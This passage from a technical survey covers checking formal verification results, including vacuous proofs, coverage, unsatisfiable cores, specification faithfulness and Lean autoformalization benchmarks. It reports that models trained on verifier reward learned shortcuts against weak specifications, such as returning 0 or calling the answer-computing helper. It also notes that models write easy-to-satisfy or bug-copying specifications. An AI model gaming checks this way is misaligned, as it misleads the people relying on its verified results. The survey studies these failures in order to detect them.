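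Dafny still proved that these programs terminate and that their operations are well defined, but it proved nothing general about their results. The examples in the prompt had no postconditions either. They contained test cases, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the figures describe the form of the programs and do not measure the rate of vacuous proofs.

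It matters which checks are enabled, as well as how many. Kolyakov and colleagues found that the CBMC projects in their study enabled 96.9% of the default checks but only 52.8% of the optional ones. The Kani projects used all the default checks and none of the optional ones. Only two of the 12 CBMC projects checked for memory leaks, so a successful run in the other ten is not evidence that the code has no leaks.

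### Line coverage

CBMC measures coverage by dividing the program into blocks of straight-line code and using the solver to look for an input and a path that reach each block. According to CBMC's *Coverage checking*, unexpectedly low coverage usually means that the harness models too little of the program's state or restricts it too much. For example, an invalid packet length limited the FreeRTOS harness to 10.76% of the code. A coverage run can take longer than verification because a program may have many more blocks than properties.

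Kolyakov and colleagues measured coverage for 1,781 verification artifacts. The median was 98%, and 45% of the artifacts covered every reachable line. They then investigated the 124 artifacts with coverage below half:

| Reason for low coverage | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| The harness fixes inputs or settings and tests a narrow case | 63 |
| The tool counts functions that the analysis cannot reach | 46 |
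| A contract replaces a function, so its callees never run | 7 |
| Execution ends before the intended assertions | 8 |

Only the last eight were vacuous, so low coverage is a reason to inspect a harness, but it usually has a more ordinary explanation. In 41 of the 46 counting problems, the unreachable functions were one-line placeholders, and excluding them raised the median coverage to 96%.

High coverage doesn't rule out vacuity either. An implication whose condition is never true sits on a line that the analysis does reach.

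Measuring coverage across a whole project can expose a gap that no single harness shows. The harnesses for FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, a networking library, include 85% of its functions in the analysis but run at least one line in only 42% of them. In xln, a payment network, the 28 artifacts covered none of the library's functions.

### Which assumptions the proof used

A solver can also report which facts it needed. Tomb and Joshi built this into Dafny by giving each assumption and assertion a label that the solver can switch off. For the three-line harness, with labels a and b on the two halves of the assumption and g on the assertion, the query is:

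a ∧ b ∧ g ∧ (a ⇒ n > 10) ∧ (b ⇒ n < 5) ∧ ¬(g ∧ 1 = 2)

The solver finds that no values satisfy this and returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of labels whose constraints conflict. Here the core contains a and b, which together require `n` to be above 10 and below 5. It does not contain g, the assertion's label, so the proof did not depend on what the assertion says.

g has to appear in a genuine proof. Suppose the harness assumes `n < 5` and asserts `n < 10`. Without the assumption that g is true, the solver could set g to false, which would make ¬(g ∧ n < 10) true and remove the conflict.

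The core also reveals less serious problems. The proof did not need any assumption that is missing from the core. In one of Tomb and Joshi's examples, a binary search requires a sorted list, but Dafny proves only that the search stays within the list. The core omits the sorting requirement and the two `return` statements, which could return anything without affecting the proof.

CBMC offers a cruder version of this test with the option `--no-assumptions`, which makes it ignore the user's assumptions. If verification still succeeds, the result didn't depend on them, since assumptions can only remove executions.

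Tomb and Joshi tried their method on four Dafny projects with about 22,800 proof goals. It gave 707 warnings, about three quarters of them for redundant assumptions or assertions. Another 69 came from a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to programs, and Dafny's developers have since corrected it. Seventeen came from a literal `assume false`, which programmers had used to avoid difficult proofs. Another 31 were intentional proofs by contradiction. Programmers can silence such warnings with a `{:contradiction}` label, so a reviewer of model-written Dafny should look for that label too.

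On the one project where Tomb and Joshi could compare the methods, testing with `assert false` gave 2,897 warnings, against 78 for their own method, and took longer. Their method raised average query times by 20% to 73%, mostly because of a few hard queries, and the number of failed proofs across the four projects rose from 6 to 28. It can also miss vacuous proofs, because the solver's core may include labels that the proof didn't need.

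### Errors in 2,005 existing artifacts

Kolyakov and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how such mistakes arise in practice. They chose 12 C projects that use CBMC and 12 Rust projects that use Kani from 1,602 candidate repositories, favoring popular and mature projects. These 24 projects contain 2,005 verification artifacts, each combining a harness with its source files, settings and contracts. The median harness is seven lines long.

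GPT-6.1-sol read the harnesses and flagged properties that might not express what their writers meant. One of the researchers reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects. The model may have missed other errors.

The errors fall into two classes. In 24 harnesses the property itself was wrong, and in 11 the harness checked it on the wrong cases:

| Class | Error | Harnesses |
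|---|---|---|
| Wrong property | "Old" value refers to the same memory as the new one | 8 |
| Wrong property | Operators apply in an unintended order | 5 |
| Wrong property | Assignment in place of a comparison | 3 |
| Wrong property | Comparison uses the wrong expressions | 3 |
| Wrong property | Wrong operator for testing whether a value belongs to a set | 2 |
| Wrong property | Check on an unchanged original instead of its modified copies | 1 |
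| Wrong property | Wrong range for a return value | 1 |
| Wrong property | Statement about a return value that is always true | 1 |
| Wrong cases | Wrong condition on the inputs | 8 |
| Wrong cases | Contradictory or ineffective condition around an assertion | 3 |

The most frequent property error occurred in mlkem-native, a cryptography library. A contract was supposed to require that a function leave a buffer unchanged in certain cases. The contract saved the buffer's address instead of its contents, so it compared the buffer with itself.

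In s2n-tls, which encrypts network connections, a harness checked whether the code had combined two bytes correctly:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

C gives `==` higher precedence than `|`, so the assertion `(hi << 8) | lo == *dest` means `(hi << 8) | (lo == *dest)`. If `hi` is 1 and `lo` is 0, the correct result is 256. Suppose the code stores 7 instead. The comparison gives 0, but `256 | 0` is 256, which C treats as true, so the assertion passes. It can fail only when `hi` is 0.

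A harness in x86_64, a Rust library for processor features, used the condition `addr != A || addr != B`, where A and B are different addresses. No address equals both, so the condition is always true. The proof for normal operation assumed the condition was false, which left no inputs to check.

These three kinds of error affected 21 harnesses in four projects, and all 21 verified successfully. Overall, 34 of the 35 faulty harnesses (97%) verified, the same rate as for the whole collection, so a successful run did not help identify the faulty ones.

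An `assert(false)` after the assumptions would expose the error in x86_64 but not the other two, because the verifier does reach those assertions with real inputs. Finding those two errors requires a test of the property itself, such as deliberately breaking the code to see whether verification fails.

People wrote most of these artifacts, so the study provides a baseline but no error rate for language models. Kolyakov and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in three projects, covering 5.2% of the artifacts. This share is probably too low because they did not count hifitime, a Rust time library with 153 artifacts. Delmas and colleagues report using an AI assistant for its 153 current proofs. Including hifitime would raise the share to about 13%.

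### Assumptions that pass all of these tests

Full coverage doesn't show that a loop bound is large enough. The string-copy defects that took a larger bound to detect were in code the analysis had already covered.

An assumption can also be satisfiable and still exclude the one input that matters. The stub that limits `get_record_count` to results below 10 does this, yet it passes nearly every test described here.

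The only clue is the list of facts used in the proof. The list must include `r < 10`, because without that assumption the loop can write to `dst[10]`. An engineer who reads the list would know to compare this assumption with the real function, although nothing in the list shows that the assumption is wrong.

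## Checking specifications against what the program was meant to do

Engineers can check an assumption about `get_record_count` by reading its code. A specification is harder to check because it has to match what somebody wanted, which is usually described only in ordinary language. The verifier never uses that description, so a successful proof is no evidence that the specification is right.

### A sorting function that returns an empty list

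Suppose a model specifies a function that sorts numbers and requires only that the output is in order. In Dafny it could look like this:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and `|b|` is the length of `b`. The body ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny still verifies it, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A vacuity probe would not catch this, since the function runs normally on every input.

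The missing clause has to require that the output contains the same numbers as the input, and it is easy to get wrong. For the input `[3, 1, 3]`, the right output is `[1, 3, 3]`. Different versions of the clause accept different outputs:

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same set of values | In order, same multiset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 3, 3]` (right) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
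| `[]` | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `[0, 0, 0]` | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `[1, 3]` | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| `[1, 1, 3]` | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

A multiset records how often each value occurs, so only the last version rejects all four wrong outputs. Adding `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` makes the empty-list body fail verification, and a real sorting function can still pass.

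A specification is too weak if it accepts wrong behavior, and too strong if it rejects correct behavior. Changing `<=` to `<` in `Sort` would make the specification too strong, because it would reject `[1, 3, 3]`, and no sorting function could satisfy it on lists with repeated numbers.

For preconditions, the consequences are reversed. A specification with precondition Pre and postcondition Post accepts input x with output y when this formula is true:

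Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

Weakening Post or strengthening Pre makes the formula easier to satisfy. If `Sort` required a non-empty list, the proof would not cover empty lists. A precondition that is too weak can make a correct program fail, for example if a binary search must also work on unsorted lists.

### Conflicting uses of "sound" and "complete"

Researchers use the same words for opposite errors. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if it accepts only what the written problem allows, and complete if it accepts everything the problem allows. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the specification with the program instead, and calls the specification sound if it accepts everything the program does. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "correct" and "complete".

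| Source | Not too weak | Not too strong | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | sound | complete | the written problem |
| Misu and colleagues | complete | correct | runs of a trusted program |
| Huang and colleagues | complete | sound | the program itself |

The postcondition `ensures true`, which accepts any output, is sound for Huang and colleagues and unsound for Agarwal and colleagues.

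### Right and wrong answers from programming contests

The most direct test uses inputs and outputs whose status somebody already knows. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with a function that finds the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if k is absent. Each kind of test catches a different mistake:

| Test | Specification should | Mistake it catches |
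|---|---|---|
| List 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | accept the input | precondition forbids repeated numbers |
| List 3, 2, 3 | reject the input | precondition checks only the length |
| First list, k = 24, output −1 | accept the output | postcondition has no "not found" case |
| First list, k = 20, output 3 | reject the output | postcondition allows any position that holds 20 |

The benchmark uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Models had to turn each written problem into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. Codeforces supplies plenty of right answers. The wrong ones came mostly from "hacks", inputs that contestants submit to break a rival's program. The specification had to reject any wrong answer the rival's program gave, and the precondition had to reject any input that Codeforces ruled invalid. The average problem had 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs.

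Verus specifications are logical formulas that do not normally run. For each test, the evaluator first has Verus try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the example. If the proof fails, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust and runs it.

| Model | Passed every test of right behavior | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| gpt5.3-codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
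| opus4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Three open-weight models passed all tests on only 21.5% to 25.5% of problems, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. The difference between the two columns is the share of problems for which the specification was too weak, which is almost one in five for gpt5.3-codex.

In one problem, the program had to pair up numbers that share no factor above 1. gpt5.3-codex's specification required only that the two numbers are not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. In another, the program had to choose four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given formula, and the model's specification accepted any rectangle. Misunderstanding the problem does not explain most of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues could test gpt5.3-codex's ordinary code on 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and the model solved 153 of them in Python.

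A check that takes less work is to have a model read the specification and judge whether it matches the problem. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with gpt5.3-codex judging its own specifications. It accepted 49 of the 191 (26%) that compiled but failed at least one test, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test. The 49 acceptances are clear mistakes, because each of those specifications failed a test. The 26 rejections may not all be mistakes, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong. The number of wrong specifications such a judge accepts in practice also depends on how many the model writes.

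### Altered outputs

Most programs have no archive of hacks, so Misu and colleagues create wrong answers by altering right ones. They run a trusted version of a Java method, record its output, and then change that output. For example, an integer o becomes o ± 1, o ± 2 or 0. They then replace the method's body with a stub that fixes the input and output, and have OpenJML, a verifier for Java, attempt one proof that the specification accepts this input-output pair and another that it rejects it. The test counts only if one of the two proofs succeeds.

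One example is `changeCase`, which swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a specification that requires the input to be between `A` and `z` and guarantees only that a lowercase letter produces some uppercase letter. OpenJML verified the method against this specification without revealing two faults in it. The postcondition is too weak, because it allows `Q` as the result for `a` and anything for `B`. The precondition is too strong, because it excludes `+`, which the method handles correctly.

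In the October revision of a paper first posted in April 2026, Misu and colleagues tested 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had verified, most of them from language models and the rest from two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Several of the models were old, including GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

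Houdini, the pruning algorithm described earlier for loop invariants, had the highest verification rate, reaching 94% on one of the two benchmarks. The verifier assumes that preconditions are true and never refutes one, so Houdini keeps them all, even when they contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the preconditions excluded every valid input.

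The tests are reasonably good for detecting large differences but only roughly accurate for a single specification. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications without seeing the scores, and the test results matched their judgments on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that exclude valid inputs.

Coding agents can also use the scores as feedback. With only a verifier, Codex wrote specifications that met the three-quarters standard for 60% of 120 tasks. When it could also run these tests, the share rose to 75%, measured on examples it had not seen. Claude Code's share rose from 52% to 62%, but the proportion of its specifications that verified fell from 86% to 74%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

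### Mutated programs

A mutation tool can also produce wrong behavior by changing an operator or a constant in the program. The verifier then checks the changed program, called a mutant, against the same specification. If the mutant verifies, the specification allows the mutant's behavior. This would also expose the faulty s2n-tls assertion, since a mutant that stored only the low byte would still satisfy it.

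FormalBench, an earlier benchmark, scores a specification by the share of mutants (copies of the program with small changes) that fail verification against it. Misu and colleagues tried this scoring on `changeCase` with 33 mutants. An exact specification scored 0.94, the faulty one 0.36, and an empty one 0.09. The exact specification could not reach 1 because two mutants behave the same as the original. The empty one should have scored 0, but some mutants failed because OpenJML could not prove a range check in the altered code.

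Such accidental failures are common. On 55 specifications, only 27% of the failures came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant, and another 32% were timeouts. Even so, the mutation score correlated more strongly with the students' ratings of these specifications than the altered-output score did (0.72 versus 0.45). The mutation score therefore ranks specifications well, but it helps little in repairing them because it does not show which clause is wrong.

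### Why a failed proof is ambiguous

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, run the mutants instead of verifying them, and record the wrong outputs. They have models write specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems, using the proof assistant Rocq. To test a specification, a model has to prove that the specification accepts a particular input and output.

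A successful proof is conclusive because Rocq checks it. As with loop invariants, a failed attempt could mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover is too weak to find a proof.

Even a strong prover often fails to prove every test when there are many. The average problem has about 756 correct outputs. If each proof succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, a correct specification would pass all 756 about once in 2,000 attempts. The model reuses its first proof as a pattern, so real proofs are not independent, but requiring all of them still greatly lowers the success rate. Yang and colleagues wrote their own specifications for all 164 problems and had experts review them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover they tried, proved the first test for 75.6% of these specifications and every test for 30.5%.

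Model-written specifications scored between 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 28.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Carefully reviewed human specifications scored only 30.5%, so the 28.0% doesn't mean that the other 72% were wrong.

Some specifications were certainly wrong. One problem was to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a condition that requires every position of the answer to be no later than every position of a longest string. For the list `["a", "a"]`, the answer `"a"` occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the condition requires 1 ≤ 0, which is false. The specification is therefore too strong, but Rocq still compiled it.

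For wrong outputs, the ambiguity favors the specification, which passes if the model finds no proof that it accepts the output. The 1,640 wrong outputs eliminated no specification from any of the six models. Yang and colleagues conclude that a specification that accepts all the right outputs is usually precise as well. But the model may also have missed some proofs, since it attempts one only when it has already judged that the specification accepts the wrong output. Spec-Harness avoids this problem by requiring a proof that the specification rejects the wrong output.

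### Comparison with a second specification

If two people write specifications independently, a tool can try to prove that each implies the other. A proof in both directions covers every input, so it is stronger evidence than any number of tests. Yang and colleagues had 29 problems for which both a human and a model had written a specification that passed their tests. They proved the two specifications equivalent for nine problems. For three more they proved only one direction, but on inspection these pairs were equivalent too. The other 17 are unresolved.

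The second specification may also be wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a function that searches a list for an item by name and reports whether it found it. The reference specification in their dataset required a matching item whenever the function reports success but required nothing when it reports failure, so a function that always answers "not found" satisfies it. The reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. Proving that a new specification is at least as strong as this one would be weak evidence that the new one is right.

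### Specifications that repeat the program's bug

A model that sees the code while it writes the specification may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about counting the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only this code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C verified it at once. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it defined the count layer by layer, which is closer to the requirement's wording, but Frama-C could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula in the code. A wrong formula copied from the code would have verified just as easily as the correct one.

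To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues collected 1,403 C programs for 500 contest problems, 903 of which give wrong answers. Each model received the requirement and the program, without being told whether the program was correct. For a wrong program, a faithful specification should make verification fail. The researchers ran up to 40 test cases on each specification to classify it:

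| Model | Wrong programs verified | Specification followed the bug | Specification too weak | Wrong programs with a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 903 | 48 | 35 | 222 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 903 | 27 | 6 | 235 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 of 903 | 36 | 33 | 219 |

The rates of false passes were only 4% to 9%, but the models also had little success with correct programs. GPT-5.4-mini's specifications verified for 73 of the 500 correct programs, so more than half of its 156 successful runs were on wrong ones. For GPT-5.5, 33 of 159 successful runs were on wrong programs. These proportions depend on the mix of correct and wrong programs in the collection, about two thirds of which are wrong.

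Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification. In most other cases, verification failed for an unrelated reason, such as a syntax error or a specification that was itself wrong. The classification agreed only moderately with human analysis, and it left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, some of which may be valid. The researchers switched off the models' thinking mode, which may have lowered all the results.

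Having the model work out the postcondition from the requirement before it sees the code did little alone. The number of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose only from 676 to 680 across the three models. Adding rounds of repair raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that further repair can bring a specification closer to what the faulty code does, because the model cannot reliably tell when a failed verification is the right result.

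### Training a model on verifier success

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs and not others. If the reward depends only on the verifier, the model learns to exploit any weakness in the specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for a program that only compiled, and 0 for any change to the specification. On held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

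Tan then read the logged answers to five of these problems. One specification required only `result >= 0`, and the model had learned to return 0. In another problem, about the area of a farm, the postcondition used a helper function that calculates the answer, and the model called that function. Both programs satisfy their specifications, so Dafny correctly accepted them. The dataset was at fault, which someone had built by translating programming exercises into Dafny. Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts.

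Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider set of 2,334 tasks for how well each specification matched its description and how much of the solution it gave away. The 1,149 tasks that passed were much harder to exploit. The reward reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. In a later run, the model could revise its program after reading Dafny's error messages, and the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the filter relies on a model's judgment, some weak specifications probably passed it.

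The incentive is worse when the model also writes the specification, because it can write one that is easy to satisfy. SpecRL trains models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. A draft gets a reward of 0.05 if the system can extract Dafny code from it, another 0.15 if it compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more depending on the share of deliberately wrong outputs that its specification rejects. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, one such output is 100 for the input `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]`.

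Huang and colleagues give 0 to trivial specifications such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, and to any draft that adds an `assume` or changes the program. Without this filter, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20. A disguised version such as `ensures b == b` would still earn 0.50 if the filter missed it.

On 232 programs from a different dataset, a model with 7 billion parameters verified 16.8% in at least one of eight attempts, up from 11.2% before this training. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21% to 27%. In a smaller model, removing the reward for rejecting wrong outputs produced weaker specifications. Removing the reward for verification produced specifications that rejected more wrong outputs but verified less often than before the training.

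For the function that searches by name, the trained model's specification rejected all eight wrong outputs. Training with an alternative reward, which gave full marks for matching or exceeding the reference specification, produced a specification that rejected five. That specification already exceeded the weak reference, so improving it would not have increased the reward.

### What tests cannot settle

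A single example can refute a specification, but passing every test shows only that the specification is right about the examples tested. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few dozen tests of each kind catch nearly all the errors that their full collection catches. Running only that many saves time, but the finding doesn't show how many errors the full collection misses.

A test is also only as reliable as its expected answer. Verus-SpecGym takes its expected answers from the contest site, so they are independent of both the model and the program. Spec-Harness takes them from a trusted implementation. SpecRL takes them from the program being specified, so a bug in that program can cause training to reward a specification for rejecting the right answer.

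Sometimes nobody has decided what the right answer is. Suppose `Sort` orders records of people by age. The two clauses about order and multisets allow two people aged 30 to appear in either order. The specification is too weak if the user wanted ties to keep their original order, but right if the user did not care. A tool can find this case and show the user both outputs, but only the user can say whether both are acceptable.

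## Checking formal statements of mathematics against the original

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language such as Lean. A model takes a textbook theorem and states it in Lean, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof. The translation is faithful if it means the same as the original. Like a program specification, it has to match a text that the checking tool does not process.

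Mathematics does offer one extra clue. A textbook theorem is normally true, so a translation that turns out to be false must contain a mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a plausible attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. In slightly different notation, it reads:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, so `x = y = z = 0` with `n = 3` is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, because Lean only checks that each expression makes sense. Somebody can discover this mistake by trying to prove the statement and failing, but a mistake that leaves the statement provable is much harder to notice.

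### A false claim about powers of 3

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example in which the type of one variable makes a false claim provable. It runs roughly as follows. Suppose 3ˣ = 5. Then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45, and x is about 1.465. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which makes the claim false, and gave both versions to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina made `x` a real number in the true version and a natural number in the false one:

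```lean
theorem original (x : ℝ) (h : (3:ℝ)^x = 5) : (3:ℝ)^(x+2) = 45 := by sorry
theorem altered  (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5)     : 3^(x+2) = 51     := by sorry
```

If `x` is a natural number, `3^x` is 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. No `x` satisfies the hypothesis `h`, so `altered` is vacuously true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

| Conclusion | `x` is real | `x` is natural |
|---|---|---|
| `3^(x+2) = 45` | true | true, but vacuous |
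| `3^(x+2) = 51` | false | true, but vacuous |

The natural-number version is unfaithful even with the right answer, 45, since it is true for the wrong reason.

### How many compiling statements are faithful

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations that compile are wrong. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks. An output was accepted if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

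Every system produced more statements that compiled than statements the judges accepted, with gaps of 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. An agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search the library and read Lean's error messages had the largest gap. Of its statements, 198 compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). Three people then reviewed the 67 rejected outputs, and the majority found 54 of them wrong and 13 faithful. An expert also reviewed 70 outputs that both judges had accepted and found 67 faithful.

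Most of the agent's gain in compiling came from access to Lean's error messages, and nearly half of the additional statements that compiled failed the faithfulness test. Revising a statement until it compiles creates the same incentive as in program verification, because the model can succeed by dropping the part that caused the error.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those translated by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had translated itself without tools. The 54 rejections for the two newer models mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. A review by other models classed only four as translation errors, though that count deserves some caution because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers. Lean also proved that nine pairs of outputs were equivalent even though the judge had graded them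 differently, so the judge was clearly making mistakes.

Graduate mathematics is harder, partly because Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacks many of the definitions. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) contains about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs and other items from 103 graduate textbooks. Some of its results for theorems, examples and exercises are below. "Correct" means the statement compiled and a judge model found it faithful.

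| Model | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina 7B | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Goedel 32B | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, best prompt | 21.7% | 7.8% |
| ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 9.8% |

Kimina's output compiled most often but had the fewest correct statements of the four models, so compile rates are a poor way to choose between them. The best result for definitions was 16.7% correct, and on about 700 items that depend on long chains of earlier definitions, it was 2.6%. These percentages are rough because the judge agreed with human labels on only 75% of theorem statements and 80% of definitions. They are also probably too low for current frontier models, since the models tested were fairly small and open-weight.

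### Equivalence with a reference statement

If someone has already written a correct Lean version, a tool can try to prove that the new statement and this reference imply each other. This suits benchmarks and large projects that formalize their main results before proving them, but most mathematics has no such reference.

A test for plain logical equivalence accepts statements that mean different things. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are equivalent in Lean, because Mathlib contains proofs of both. If Q is provable, a prover can show that P implies Q by ignoring P and proving Q directly. The two Lean theorems about powers of 3, `original` and `altered`, are also both provable, so the test would accept `altered` as a match for `original`. A stronger prover makes this problem worse because it can prove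 more statements outright.

BEq, a widely used version of the test, therefore limits the proof search and checks that each proof contains the other statement's name. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) replaced BEq's language model with fixed strategies and named the result BEq+. One strategy applies the known statement to the goal, then tries to derive the statement's hypotheses from the goal's.

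These limits make BEq miss many faithful translations. In *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), BEq recognized 46.7% of the correct translations on the miniF2F benchmark and 16.3% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. Of the translations it accepted, 98.3% were correct on miniF2F and 100% on ProofNet.

That precision depends on the pairs being tested. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to probe the weak points of BEq+, and it accepted 54 of them. BEq+ can make this mistake because a proof can mention the other statement without needing it. Their method, SemantEq, examines the finished proof and allows only certain steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. SemantEq accepted none of the 100 pairs. On an ordinary test set, it recognized 65.6% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 61.8% for BEq+.

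They also let a language model write the equivalence proofs. With two of the four prompts, the model proved both directions for about 40% of the non-equivalent pairs, and Lean accepted those proofs. An audit of the steps rejected all of them and raised the share of equivalent pairs recognized to 81.1%. Using a model to write the proofs therefore helps, as long as a fixed rule decides which proofs to accept.

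An error in the reference undermines all of these methods, because a translation that copies the error passes. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 Lean 4 entries in ProofNet (31.8%).

### Trying to refute the translation

A tool can also try to prove that the translation is false, or that its hypotheses contradict each other. Neither test needs a reference. If `x` is real and the conclusion is 51, the value x ≈ 1.465 refutes the claim. If `x` is natural, the tool can prove that `h` is impossible, much as `assert(false)` exposes contradictory assumptions in a harness.

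A contradiction in a formal statement can be hard to spot. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence, since shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing, so no N above 0 could meet the requirement.

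A refutation counts against the translation only if the original is true, and some originals are false. One benchmark problem states that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy are given by x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. But x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation and makes the left side of the formula √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula swaps x and u. Since the original is false, a faithful translation would be false too.

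Even if the tool finds no refutation, the statement may be true but different from the original. The AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of Problem 124 from a collection of problems by Paul Erdős, and only then did anyone notice that the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős intended. An unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

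Ammanamanchi and colleagues built such tests into a set of automatic checkers and ran them on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, most of which concern the way Lean gives every operation a result. In Lean, 2 / 0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. A checker looks for such an operation and tries to prove that the problem case cannot arise, for example that the divisor is never 0. If it can't find a proof, it issues a warning.

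| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Natural-number subtraction that may stop at 0 | 796 |
| Function such as a root or logarithm outside its domain | 540 |
| Integer division that may round | 538 |
| Use of an axiom | 199 |
| Counterexample to the theorem | 79 |

The remaining findings belong to smaller categories or ones the researchers did not list separately. Dividing 4,833 by the number of problems would not give an error rate, because the audit counts the same problem again in each released version of a benchmark. It covers 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. Many warnings are also harmless. On ProverBench, a language model that reread the surrounding code dismissed 35% of the warnings without dismissing any confirmed defect.

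Lean can mechanically confirm 398 of the 4,833 findings, which makes these certified findings more reliable than the rest. Half of them, 199, are uses of axioms in ProverBench, which a prover could cite instead of solving the problem. The other 199 include the counterexamples and the theorems with contradictory hypotheses.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and scores fell when the researchers switched from ProofNet to its corrected version.

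The checkers cannot detect a formal statement that is true but differs from the original, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also had language models look for mismatches. On 92 problems chosen because their labels were known, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors. Only 24% of its reports were right, so a person would still have to read most of the problems.

### Comparing what follows from each version

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, propose Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, a test that needs no reference. They motivate it with the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K has a maximum. A faithful version requires one x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x) for all y in K. Swapping the two quantifiers gives "for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which compiles and which any prover can prove, since it is trivially true when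 x equals y.

The method works roughly like this:

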